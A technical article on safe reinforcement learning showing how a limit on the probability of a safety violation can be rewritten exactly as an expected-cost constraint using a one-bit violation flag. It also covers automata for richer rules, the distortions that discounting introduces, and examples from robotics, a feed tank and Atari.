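# Writing a limit on the probability of violation as a limit on expected cost in reinforcement learning

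## Limits on probability and limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, through trial and reward, to act over a sequence of steps. Safe reinforcement learning adds a rule that the learned behaviour should respect, such as keeping a robot out of a danger zone. Most real tasks involve chance, so such a rule rarely holds in every run, and somebody has to specify how much violation is acceptable. One can limit either the probability that a run contains a violation or the average amount of violation per run. People tend to ask for a limit on the probability, while most algorithms work with a limit on the average. A limit on probability can be written as a limit on an average if one averages the right quantity.

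### Markov decision processes and expected cost

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the agent (the program that chooses actions) observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, collects a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to the end. In the humanoid-robot experiments in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), an episode lasts ten seconds and the robot chooses an action 50 times a second, which makes 500 steps.

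A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state s a probability π(a | s) for each action a. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. It varies from run to run, so the aim is to maximise its expectation,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that π can produce. Many papers also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Tasks with episodes of fixed length can do without it.

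A constrained MDP has a second signal, a cost c(s, a), and a limit d on the mean total cost. The problem is then to maximise J(π) subject to

C(π) = E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a limit on expected cost among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement, and attributes its popularity to the cost having the same structure as the reward. Any method that computes an expected return can also compute an expected cost.

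The shared structure is easiest to see through the occupancy measure, the expected number of visits that a policy makes to each state and action:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Expected return is then Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) and expected cost is Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a), both summed over all states and actions. Both are linear in μ. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) sets out the standard argument for the discounted case with finitely many states and actions. The occupancy measures that some policy can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, so the best policy within the cost limit can be found by solving a linear program. For episodes of finite length, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) keeps a separate table of visit probabilities for each time step. A policy can be recovered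 from these tables by dividing the probability of being in s and taking a at time t by the total probability of being in s at time t.

A linear program needs to know the transition probabilities. Learning algorithms more often use the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP whose reward is r − λc, apart from the constant λd. The best policy for it follows from a Bellman equation, a recursion that one works backwards from the last step:

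Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

Here Vₜ(s) is the highest expected total of reward minus weighted cost that the agent can obtain from state s at time t onwards. Each step of the recursion uses only the values for the next time step, so the computation stays manageable even when the number of possible episodes is enormous. An outer search then raises λ if the resulting policy's expected cost is above d and lowers it if the expected cost is below d. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) applies a scheme of this kind to Mars terrain with four million states at each time step. In the paper's simulations, the search over λ typically converged within 10 to 30 rounds.

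At the optimum, the multiplier is also the rate at which the return increases as one relaxes the limit, and it is zero when the limit does not bind. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, interpret it as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy.

### Chance constraints over an episode and at each step

A chance constraint limits a probability. Let U be the set of unsafe states and let δ be the tolerated probability, the largest share of episodes in which a violation is acceptable. The constraint is

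P(sₜ ∈ U for at least one t) ≤ δ.

Chen and colleagues call a policy (1−δ)-safe when, with probability at least 1−δ, the state stays in the safe set at every step of the episode. Control engineers call this condition a "joint" chance constraint because it covers all the steps together.

A weaker requirement sets a separate limit at each step, P(sₜ ∈ U) ≤ δ for every t. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) call it "stage-wise" in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*. They explain that it is common in tasks without an end because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, which makes a joint limit impossible to meet. For tasks that end, they argue that a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful.

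The gap between the requirements can be very large. If each step of a 100-step episode, considered alone, is unsafe with probability 1% and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the violations instead always occur together, so that one episode in a hundred is unsafe at every step and the others have no violations, the probability is 1%. A stage-wise limit cannot distinguish these cases because they have the same per-step probabilities and differ only in how the steps correlate.

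Sufficiently strict per-step limits can still guarantee a joint limit. By the union bound, a limit of 0.05% at each of 100 steps keeps the probability of any violation within 5%, however the violations are correlated. Such limits may be more cautious than the task requires. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) found that, in the setting it studied, the required per-step probability of safety approaches 1 very fast as the mission gets longer, until the limits effectively ban any violation.

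### Why people state a probability

The person responsible for a system can usually say how often it may fail. Ono and colleagues give the landings of two Mars rovers as an example. Before each spacecraft entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct its course by checking the probability of a safe landing against a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Such a threshold is already a limit on probability. An engineer can also test it by counting failures. Mestres and colleagues report the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the probability limited by a joint chance constraint.

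An alternative is to drop the limit and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system is unsafe. Ono and colleagues object that the size of the penalty is arbitrary, whereas stakeholders usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. Experiments by Mestres and colleagues support this objection. They trained a humanoid robot to squat with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm), and a penalty for unsafe states gave about the same safety and performance as their constrained method, as long as they chose the size of the penalty well. The right size depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

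Limiting an average still makes sense where harm accumulates, as with wear on a machine, because twice as much wear is twice as bad. American safety rules for rocket launches use both kinds of limit, as set out in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The probability of any individual member of the public becoming a casualty must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁶ per launch. The expected number of casualties among the public as a whole, excluding people in aircraft and staff at neighbouring sites, must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a single casualty would meet this collective limit, and so would a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred casualties.

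### A delivery robot with two routes

In a hypothetical example, a robot makes deliveries in episodes of 100 steps, and its owner tolerates a violation in at most 5% of episodes, so δ = 0.05. The robot can take a short route through a crowded yard or a long route around it.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 6 |
| Episodes with a violation | 10% | 1% |
| Unsafe steps in such an episode | 20 | 2 |
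| Mean unsafe steps per episode | 2 | 0.02 |
| Share of all steps that are unsafe | 2% | 0.02% |

The robot can also choose its route by tossing a coin at the start of each episode, with no randomisation after that. Schmid and colleagues call this a mixed policy. If the coin picks the short route with probability p, the expected return is 6 + 4p and the probability of a violation is 0.01 + 0.09p. A fair coin gives an expected return of 8 and a violation in 5.5% of episodes, which is slightly above the limit.

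Used on its own, the short route exceeds the owner's limit by a factor of two. Suppose an engineer turns "at most 5%" into a constrained MDP by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and allowing a mean total of 5 per episode, which is 5% of the steps. The short route has a mean total of 0.10 × 20 = 2, well below the limit of 5. Since it also has the highest return, an optimal solution to this constrained MDP sends the robot through the yard every time. The mean is low because nine in ten episodes have no unsafe steps, and it doesn't show that the unsafe steps are concentrated in the remaining tenth.

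A stage-wise limit may also hold despite the breach. The figures in the table determine only the average of the hundred per-step probabilities, which is 2%. If the bad stretch comes early in some episodes and late in others, so that the risk is spread evenly over the steps, each step is unsafe with probability 2%, which is within a limit of 5% per step.

Chen and colleagues give the most general form of the objection to averages, which is that a limit on expected cost permits violations in every trajectory as long as their amount stays within the limit. A robot that strayed into danger for exactly two steps on every delivery would have the same average as the short route but a violation probability of 100%. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, make the related point that an expected-cost constraint does not directly control the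 probability of rare, very costly events.

The phrase "with high probability" in a paper's safety theorem may refer to something other than the probability that an episode exceeds the cost limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that every policy chosen during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. This probability is over the randomness in the learning process. As the paper points out, the guarantee does not bound how often a single episode exceeds the limit.

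### A probability is an expectation

The link between the two kinds of limit is an elementary identity. For any event A, let 1{A} be the variable that equals 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. Its expectation is 1 · P(A) + 0 · (1 − P(A)), and so

P(A) = E[1{A}].

The launch rule contains an example of this. A person can become a casualty at most once, so one person's probability of becoming a casualty equals the expected number of casualties counting only that person. The two can differ only for a group, where the number of casualties can exceed 1.

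Let A be the event that the episode contains a violation, and let Z = 1{A} be the episode indicator. The chance constraint is then exactly E[Z] ≤ δ. For the robot, E[Z] is 0.10 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one, so a limit of 0.05 correctly rules out the short route. This looks like a constrained MDP with cost Z and limit d = δ.

It is not yet one, because a constrained MDP charges its cost step by step, as a sum of terms c(sₜ, aₜ), and Z is not such a sum. Let Iₜ be the step indicator, equal to 1 if sₜ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Adding up the step indicators gives 20 for a bad episode on the short route, where Z is 1. The correct expression is a product,

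Z = 1 − (1 − I₁)(1 − I₂) ⋯ (1 − I₁₀₀),

since a single unsafe step is enough to turn the product into 0. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, write the probability of safety in this way, as the expectation of a product over all the steps.

If safety is the only concern, the product causes no difficulty. The highest achievable probability of staying safe follows a backward recursion that multiplies by 1 − Iₜ at each step where the Bellman equation for reward adds r(sₜ, aₜ). The difficulty arises when we want both safety and reward. Suppose that the robot is in an unsafe state at step 60. If this is its first violation, Z rises from 0 to 1 and the step should cost 1. If the robot was already unsafe at step 59, Z is already 1 and the step should cost nothing. The robot's position and speed are the same in both cases, so a cost that depends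 only on them and on the action cannot be right in both. The state would also have to include a record of past violations.

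## Turning a violation into a cost that is paid once

Tasks that stop at the first violation need no record of past violations. If a robot's episode ends as soon as it enters an unsafe state, the episode can't contain a second violation, so with a cost of 1 for that state, the total cost equals the episode indicator Z. Tasks that continue after a violation need one extra bit in the state to record whether a violation has occurred.

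### When a violation ends the episode

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, studied MDPs with "fatal" states and defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering one, whereas most work on risk in reinforcement learning at the time dealt with the variance of the return. Geibel looked for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays below a user-chosen threshold, and wrote this problem as a constrained MDP.

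Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) spelled out the construction in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They considered cases such as a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure rises too far. The return represents the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate for the return to reflect the cost of an explosion as well, for instance when lives are at stake. They therefore gave the explosion a separate signal.

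They call the dangerous states error states, and an episode ends when it reaches one. It may also end in a harmless terminal state, such as a goal. To these they add one artificial state, η. From any terminal state the agent moves to η at the next step and stays there, with no further reward or cost. The cost of moving from s to s′ is

c(s, s′) = 1 if s is an error state and s′ = η, and 0 otherwise.

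An episode that reaches an error state makes this move exactly once, and any other episode never makes it. The total cost of an episode is therefore a Bernoulli variable (one that is either 1 or 0), just like the episode indicator Z. Writing ρ(s) for the probability that an episode starting in s ends in an error state, we get their Proposition 4.1:

ρ(s) = E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ].

The agent incurs the cost when it leaves the error state, so that the formula also covers an episode that begins there. Such an episode has a risk of 1, but the agent never enters the error state from outside, so a cost incurred on entry would give 0.

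Since the risk is now an expected sum of costs, it satisfies the same kind of recursion as the expected return:

ρ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, s′) + ρ(s′) ].

Geibel and Wysotzki keep two estimates for each state and action, one of the return and one of the risk, and update both after every step. The agent takes the action with the largest value of w × return − risk. The weight w starts at 0, where the agent ignores the reward and only minimises the risk, which indicates whether the threshold is achievable. The algorithm then raises w in small steps until the risk exceeds the threshold. Dividing the criterion by w gives return − risk/w, so 1/w acts as the Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty on risk, which starts at infinity and falls as w rises.

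### The feed-tank experiment

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the method on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best if the tank releases liquid at a steady rate of 0.8, but the inflow is random. At each of the 16 steps in an episode, the controller picks one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05, and the reward is minus the squared difference between that rate and 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4 and should stay between 0.25 and 0.75 throughout the episode.

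The controller has to give up some steadiness in the outflow to keep the risk of violation down. The level changes at each step by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow, and the mean inflow starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and rises again to 1.2. With a constant outflow of 0.8, the expected level after four steps is 0.74, so a slightly larger inflow than usual takes the level over the upper limit.

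Geibel and Wysotzki compared the learned controllers with an analytical solution that Li, Wendt and colleagues had published in 2002, which relies on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. They trained each type of learned controller ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. The table gives the total squared deviation from 0.8 (lower is better), averaged over the ten policies for the learned controllers.

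| Controller | Information it uses | 20% tolerated | 10% tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical solution | Time | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned | Time and tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned | Time and its own past actions | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The controller that measures the tank level performs best by a wide margin, but it can respond to those measurements, while the analytical solution fixes all 16 outflow rates in advance. The learned controller that does not measure the level is a fairer comparison. It performs better than the analytical solution at a tolerated violation probability of 20% and worse at 10%. The main advantage of learning here is its generality, since it needs only sampled episodes and makes no assumption about the distribution of the inflows.

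A harder version of the task also required the concentrations of two substances to stay within limits. Its dynamics are nonlinear, and the inflow concentrations cluster around two values. The lowest risk achieved was 6.2%, so an owner who tolerated only 5% would have had no acceptable policy.

For contrast, they ran a method that treats risk as variability of the return, but changing its risk setting had no useful effect. A controller that always chooses 0.8 has a deviation of zero in every episode, so by that measure it carries no risk, whatever happens to the tank level. The violation therefore has to enter the calculation through a separate cost.

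The simulation ended the episode when the tank's level left the permitted range only for convenience, since a real tank would continue to operate. In this task, ending the episode does not change the best achievable reward after the first violation, which is zero either way. If the episode continued, the controller could choose 0.8 for the remaining steps without penalty, and further violations would not count against the chance constraint.

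Ending the episode at a violation would change the delivery robot's problem. A robot that strays into danger at step 60 can still finish its delivery, and ending the episode there would take away the reward from the last 40 steps. Geibel and Wysotzki point out this effect in a second experiment, on a small grid, where ending the episode early implicitly punishes the agent for entering an error state. The robot's owner asked only for a limit on the probability of violation, so the model should let the episode continue.

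### A violation flag for tasks that continue

The missing record takes up one bit. Let the violation flag fₜ be 1 if a violation has happened before step t, and 0 otherwise. For an episode with steps 1 to T, its update rule is

f₁ = 0,  fₜ₊₁ = max(fₜ, Iₜ),

where Iₜ is the step indicator. Once the flag reaches 1 it stays there. The new state is the pair (sₜ, fₜ). It has the Markov property because the next flag depends only on the current flag and on whether the current state is unsafe.

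The cost can now depend on the flag:

c(sₜ, fₜ) = (1 − fₜ) Iₜ.

A robot in danger at step 60 thus pays 1 if this is its first violation and nothing otherwise.

The proof that the total is right takes two lines. If fₜ = 0, then fₜ₊₁ = Iₜ, and if fₜ = 1, then fₜ₊₁ = 1. In both cases (1 − fₜ) Iₜ = fₜ₊₁ − fₜ, so the cost at each step is simply the change in the flag. When we add these changes up, everything cancels except the two ends:

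Σₜ (1 − fₜ) Iₜ = f_{T+1} − f₁ = f_{T+1}.

The final flag f_{T+1} is 1 exactly when the episode contains a violation, so it equals Z, and its expectation is P(violation).

The cost can also be zero during the episode and f_{T+1} at the end. The total is again Z in every episode, so both versions have the same expected total cost under any given policy. When the cost is applied at the flip, the expected cost at step t is the probability that the first violation happens at step t. The first violation can happen at only one step, so these probabilities add up to the probability of any violation.

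In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid and colleagues use the complementary bit, which starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the system leaves the safe set. The expected value of this bit at the end is the probability of safety. The bit already reflects the current state, so a value of 0 in an unsafe state could mean either a new violation or an old one. Applying the cost at the end avoids this problem. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, also by Schmid and colleagues, takes the same approach. It first assumes that the system can never leave the unsafe set, and notes that this loses no generality because one can otherwise append a bit to the state.

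Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, had already proved that an exact recursion exists on a larger state. But their extra state variable was a whole function, which they acknowledged made the problem significantly harder to solve. The flag, by contrast, at most doubles the number of states. For the Mars terrain of Ono and colleagues, that would mean eight million states per time step instead of four million.

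### Why the original state is not enough

A three-step example shows that no cost on the original states can replace the flag. Suppose the robot is either in an aisle, which is safe, or in a crowd, which is unsafe, and is always in the aisle at step 2.

| Trajectory | Z | Sum of step indicators | Costs with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| aisle, aisle, aisle | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| crowd, aisle, aisle | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
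| aisle, aisle, crowd | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| crowd, aisle, crowd | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 |

No costs assigned to places can add up to Z along every trajectory, even if a place's cost may differ from step to step. The trajectory that stays in the aisle and the one that visits the crowd twice form one pair, and the two trajectories that visit the crowd once form another. Each pair contains one aisle and one crowd at step 1, two aisles at step 2, and one aisle and one crowd at step 3, so both pairs would have the same total cost. But the values of Z add up to 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

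The trouble persists when we only want the average to be right. Let the robot start in the crowd in half of its episodes and compare two policies:

- The robot goes into the crowd at step 3 only if it started there. Half of the episodes contain a violation.
- The robot goes into the crowd at step 3 only if it started in the aisle. Every episode contains a violation.

Under both policies, the robot is in the crowd with probability 1/2 at step 1, 0 at step 2 and 1/2 at step 3. The policies therefore have identical occupancy measures on the original states. Any cost defined on those states has the same expected value under both, so no limit on it can allow the safer policy and rule out the other.

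To follow either policy, the robot has to know at step 2 where it started. The flag therefore also provides information the policy may need to choose an action.

### Richer rules and larger automata

The flag is a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of finitely many states and changes state according to its input. It has two states, "no violation yet" and "violation", and its input is whether the current place is safe. Some rules need more memory, such as "reach the target without touching an obstacle", which requires three states, "still under way", "succeeded" and "failed". *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses an auxiliary variable of this kind and again writes the probability of success as the expectation of an indicator at the end of the episode.

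In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) treat the general case, which they call regular safety properties. A rule belongs to this class if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and a finite automaton can recognise the sequences that violate it. They pair each state s of the MDP with a state q of the automaton. When the system moves to s′, the automaton moves to q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), where L(s′) lists the relevant facts about s′ and Δ is the automaton's transition rule. The combined process is also an MDP, called the product MDP. The probability of breaking the original rule equals the probability of reaching a marked automaton state in the product, so imposing a single cost on the first arrival there converts the limit on probability exactly into a limit on expected cost.

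The size of the automaton depends on what it has to keep track of. Goodall and Belardinelli test their method on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers on a limited supply of oxygen. One rule requires the submarine to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton needs 31 states because it has to count the steps. Another rule lets the submarine surface only with a diver on board, and requires it to avoid enemy hits and not run out of oxygen. This rule has more conditions, but its automaton needs only five states.

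The product can have as many states as the number of MDP states times the number of automaton states. For the game itself, where the program sees only the screen, Goodall and Belardinelli train a recurrent neural network instead of building the product. The network condenses past observations into an internal state and predicts the cost from it. It therefore has to learn to keep the record of past events, and how exact the conversion is depends on how well it learns this. Rules about accumulated amounts, such as total wear, need a running counter rather than a small automaton.

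### What discounting does to the limit

The totals so far are undiscounted, but many algorithms discount the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki explain that discounting the cost by the same factor lets reward and cost combine into one ordinary reward signal, and that their learning algorithm then provably converges in any finite MDP for a fixed weight between the two.

But a discounted one-time cost is no longer the episode indicator. Let τ be the step of the first violation. The only charge in the episode has weight γ^τ, so the expected cost is

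E[ Σₜ γᵗ (1 − fₜ) Iₜ ] = E[γ^τ],

where γ^τ counts as 0 if there is no violation. Since γ^τ is less than 1, the discounted cost underestimates the risk, and it does so more strongly the later the violation comes.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give an identity that tells us what a limit on this cost means. Let H be a random stopping time with P(H = h) = (1 − γ) γʰ for h = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is the geometric distribution, and it describes a mission that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The probability that the mission lasts at least until step t is γᵗ. If H is independent of what happens in the episode, the probability that a violation occurs before the mission ends is therefore E[γ^τ]. Written out over all possible stopping times,

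E[γ^τ] = (1 − γ) Σₕ γʰ P(violation at or before step h).

A limit of δ on the discounted cost thus requires safety with probability at least 1 − δ up to a geometrically distributed stopping time. (The constraint in the paper's main text covers the steps only up to h − 1, which would bring in one more factor of γ. The identity is exact when step h is included, as in the sum that the appendix uses.)

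Wagener and colleagues consider this form natural because a discounted return is also a weighted average over horizons of different lengths. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest reading 1 − γ as the probability of leaving the process, and think a discounted risk may suit tasks that are very long or have no end. The discounted limit is the right one if the mission really can end at each step with probability 1 − γ. But it differs from the owner's limit if the episode always lasts 100 steps and an engineer picked γ to make learning stable.

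The delivery robot shows how large the difference can be. Take γ = 0.99, for which the mean stopping time is 99 steps, almost the length of an episode. Suppose that all first violations, on either route, come at step 50. The charge is then 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 instead of 1. If the coin picks the short route with probability p, the discounted constraint is

0.605 × (0.01 + 0.09p) ≤ 0.05,

which allows p up to about 0.81. At that value 8.3% of episodes contain a violation, although the owner tolerates 5%. The undiscounted constraint would have stopped at p ≈ 0.44. The discounted version also looks better on paper, with an expected return of 9.2 compared with 7.8 (leaving the reward itself undiscounted), and the extra return comes entirely from the breach.

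The size of the error depends on γ and on when the first violation occurs. The table below shows the share of unsafe episodes that a discounted limit of 5% permits if every first violation occurs at the same step.

| Discount factor | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.4% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 5.5% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.999 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

Even a discount factor of 0.99 is too low for long episodes. The humanoid robot of Mestres and colleagues acts for 500 steps per episode. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, a policy that broke the rule in every episode, but never before step 300, would satisfy a 5% limit on the expected discounted cost.

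Discounting also makes delay worthwhile. If the robot waits 30 steps before it enters the yard, the chance of a violation may stay the same, but the discounted cost falls by about a quarter. An optimiser can then choose a policy that takes the short route more often and still stays within the cost limit.

If all episodes have the same length T, one way to correct the limit while keeping a discount is to apply the cost at the end of the episode, based on the final value of the flag. Every violation then has weight γᵀ, so limiting the expected discounted cost to γᵀδ is the same as limiting the probability of violation to δ. For the robot, the cost limit is 0.366 × 0.05, or about 0.018. If the cost is instead applied when the flag flips, the same limit still guarantees the owner's 5%, because every violation has a weight of at least γᵀ, but it is stricter than necessary. If all first violations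 happen at step 50, it allows only about 3% of episodes to be unsafe.

Goodall and Belardinelli use another method, eventual discounting, to train a backup policy that minimises the probability of breaking the rule. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) defines it for states that the agent should visit as often as possible. The discount applies only at steps in a marked state, and all other steps leave the weight unchanged. However long the first visit takes, it has weight 1. If the agent can never leave the marked state and each step there costs 1, every unsafe episode has the total

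1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

regardless of when the violation happened. The expected total is P(violation)/(1 − γ), so the matching limit is δ/(1 − γ), which is 5 for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05.

Another option is to learn with the discounted risk and check with the true one. Geibel and Wysotzki did this on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two edges, where each move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21 and the tolerated risk was 13%. Their algorithm learned from the discounted risk but used the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising the weight on reward. It found the same policy as the version that used the undiscounted risk throughout. One small grid cannot establish that the two versions agree in general, but checking the true risk at least stops the search from accepting a policy like the robot's, at 8.3%.

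### An undiscounted limit with a discounted objective

The cleanest solution is to discount the reward but not the cost, as Geibel proposed in 2001. The drawback is that violations then weigh more heavily against reward as the episode goes on, because the penalty for a violation stays at λ while a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. The relative weight of a violation is therefore λ/γᵗ, which doubles about every 14 steps for γ = 0.95. As a result, a risk worth taking early in the episode may no longer be worth taking in the same state later.

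This causes no problem in episodes of fixed length, because the backward recursion computes separate values for each time step. But a policy that depends only on the current state, and not on the time, cannot adjust. Geibel and Wysotzki warned that their algorithm might oscillate for this reason when the two discount factors differ.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, solve the problem for tasks without an end by adding three variables to the state. In the notation used here, bₜ is 1 as long as every state up to and including step t has been safe, mₜ is 1 only at the step of the first violation, and gₜ is the current discount. If the system starts in a safe state, they begin at b₀ = 1, m₀ = 0 and g₀ = 1, and the updates are

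bₜ₊₁ = bₜ (1 − Iₜ₊₁),  mₜ₊₁ = bₜ − bₜ₊₁,  gₜ₊₁ = γ gₜ.

The last of these gives gₜ = γᵗ. The objective is the expected sum of gₜ r(sₜ, aₜ), which is the usual discounted return (the paper minimises an operating cost instead, which comes to the same thing). The constraint is

E[ Σₜ mₜ ] ≤ δ,

with no discount. The marker m is necessary because b already includes the current state, and an endless task has no final step at which to collect the charge. Of the four possible combinations of b and m only three can occur: safe so far, just violated and violated earlier. The flag f, together with the current state, distinguishes the same three cases.

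A joint limit is often impossible to meet in a task without an end. The sum of the first-violation probabilities can stay below δ only if they shrink fast enough. Many papers ensure this by assuming bounded disturbances. Cordiano and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances are not necessary, using a system that settles down over time. Let ‖xₜ‖² be the squared distance from a safe resting point, and suppose that its expectation is at most cρᵗ‖x₀‖² for some constant c and some ρ below 1. If every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least a, Markov's inequality gives

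P(xₜ is unsafe) ≤ cρᵗ‖x₀‖² / a.

Summing over all t shows that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most c‖x₀‖² / (a(1 − ρ)). The chance constraint holds whenever this bound is at most δ. The argument applies, for example, to disturbances that are unbounded but scale with the distance from the resting point.

The method was tested on a simulated vehicle that moves 0.8 units per step and chooses its heading to get around a rectangular obstacle and reach the origin. Random disturbances shift it by up to 0.3 units in each direction. The tolerated probability of hitting the obstacle was 10%, and γ was 0.95, so a discounted constraint would have counted a collision at step 10 as 0.6 of a violation. In 200 simulated runs from one starting point behind the obstacle, the vehicle hit it in 4.5% of runs, and the average discounted operating cost was 528.3.

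They compared this with model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Their version planned six steps ahead and required each plan to avoid the obstacle for 25 sampled sequences of disturbances. It hit the obstacle in 17% of runs, with a cost of 672.0. More samples or more time might have improved it, because it had at most 10 seconds for each decision and often reached that limit near the obstacle.

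In a wider test of the learned controller, Cordiano and colleagues started the vehicle from 185 points around the obstacle and simulated 500 runs from each. The collision rate was within the 10% limit for 168 points, between 10% and 20% for 11, and higher for the remaining six, up to 71%. The conversion is exact, but the controller relies on neural networks that only approximate the value function. Cordiano and colleagues attribute the excess collisions to errors in that approximation or to too little training data, and suggest sampling more points in the critical regions around the obstacle.

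## What the exact conversion preserves

When the state includes the flag, the chance constraint is an ordinary limit on expected cost, so linear programming, Lagrange multipliers and dynamic programming all apply. Yet many papers describe chance constraints as nonconvex and hard to optimise. Both descriptions can be correct, because the difficulty depends on which quantities the optimiser can vary and what the policy can observe.

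### The linear program with the flag

Let μₜ(s, f, a) be the probability that at step t the robot is in state s with flag f and takes action a. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) sets out the conditions that such probabilities must satisfy in an episode of fixed length. They cannot be negative, and the probability that flows into a state must equal the probability that flows out of it. With the flag added, the problem is to maximise

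Σₜ Σ μₜ(s, f, a) r(s, a)

subject to μₜ(s, f, a) ≥ 0 and

Σₐ μ₁(s, 0, a) = P(s₁ = s),  Σₐ μ₁(s, 1, a) = 0,

Σₐ μₜ₊₁(s′, f′, a) = Σ μₜ(s, f, a) P(s′ | s, a) 1{f′ = max(f, I(s))},

Σₜ Σ μₜ(s, 0, a) I(s) ≤ δ.

Here I(s) is the step indicator for state s, and sums without a stated index run over all states, flags and actions that appear in them. The second line starts every episode with the flag at 0, and the third moves the probability forward by one step. The last line is the chance constraint. Its left side is linear in μ and is the expected one-time cost, which equals the probability of a violation.

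Every μ that meets the flow conditions comes from some policy, according to *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The division described earlier, now done separately for each value of the flag, recovers that policy. If μ is zero for every action at some state and flag value, the policy never reaches that combination, so any action will do there. If a solver stops slightly early with a feasible solution within ε of the best objective, the resulting policy is within ε of the best return, according to a result in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*.

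The linear program also shows how much randomness an optimal policy needs. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that a constrained MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy. A linear program with a bounded feasible set always has an optimal solution at a corner of that set. Without the limit on violations, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The limit adds new corners where it cuts the edges between these, and the policy at each new corner mixes two actions in one state at one time step. So some optimal policy is deterministic except in at most one state at one time step.

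### Where the nonconvexity comes from

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, by Schmid and colleagues, lists the nonconvex feasible region among the difficulties of joint chance constraints. One source of the nonconvexity is the choice of variables. Suppose a robot turns into a side street with probability x and, once there, crosses a building site with probability y. Crossing the site is always a violation, so the probability of a violation is xy. The policies (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) never violate the rule, but the policy halfway between them, (½, ½), violates it in 25% of episodes, so the feasible set in x and y is not convex.

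If we average the occupancy measures of the two safe policies instead, the robot turns into the side street in half of its episodes and never crosses the building site, so the average is as safe as the two policies. An ordinary limit on the expected number of crossings would involve the same product xy as the chance constraint. A method that adjusts the parameters of a neural network works in coordinates like x and y, so it faces a nonconvex problem with either kind of limit.

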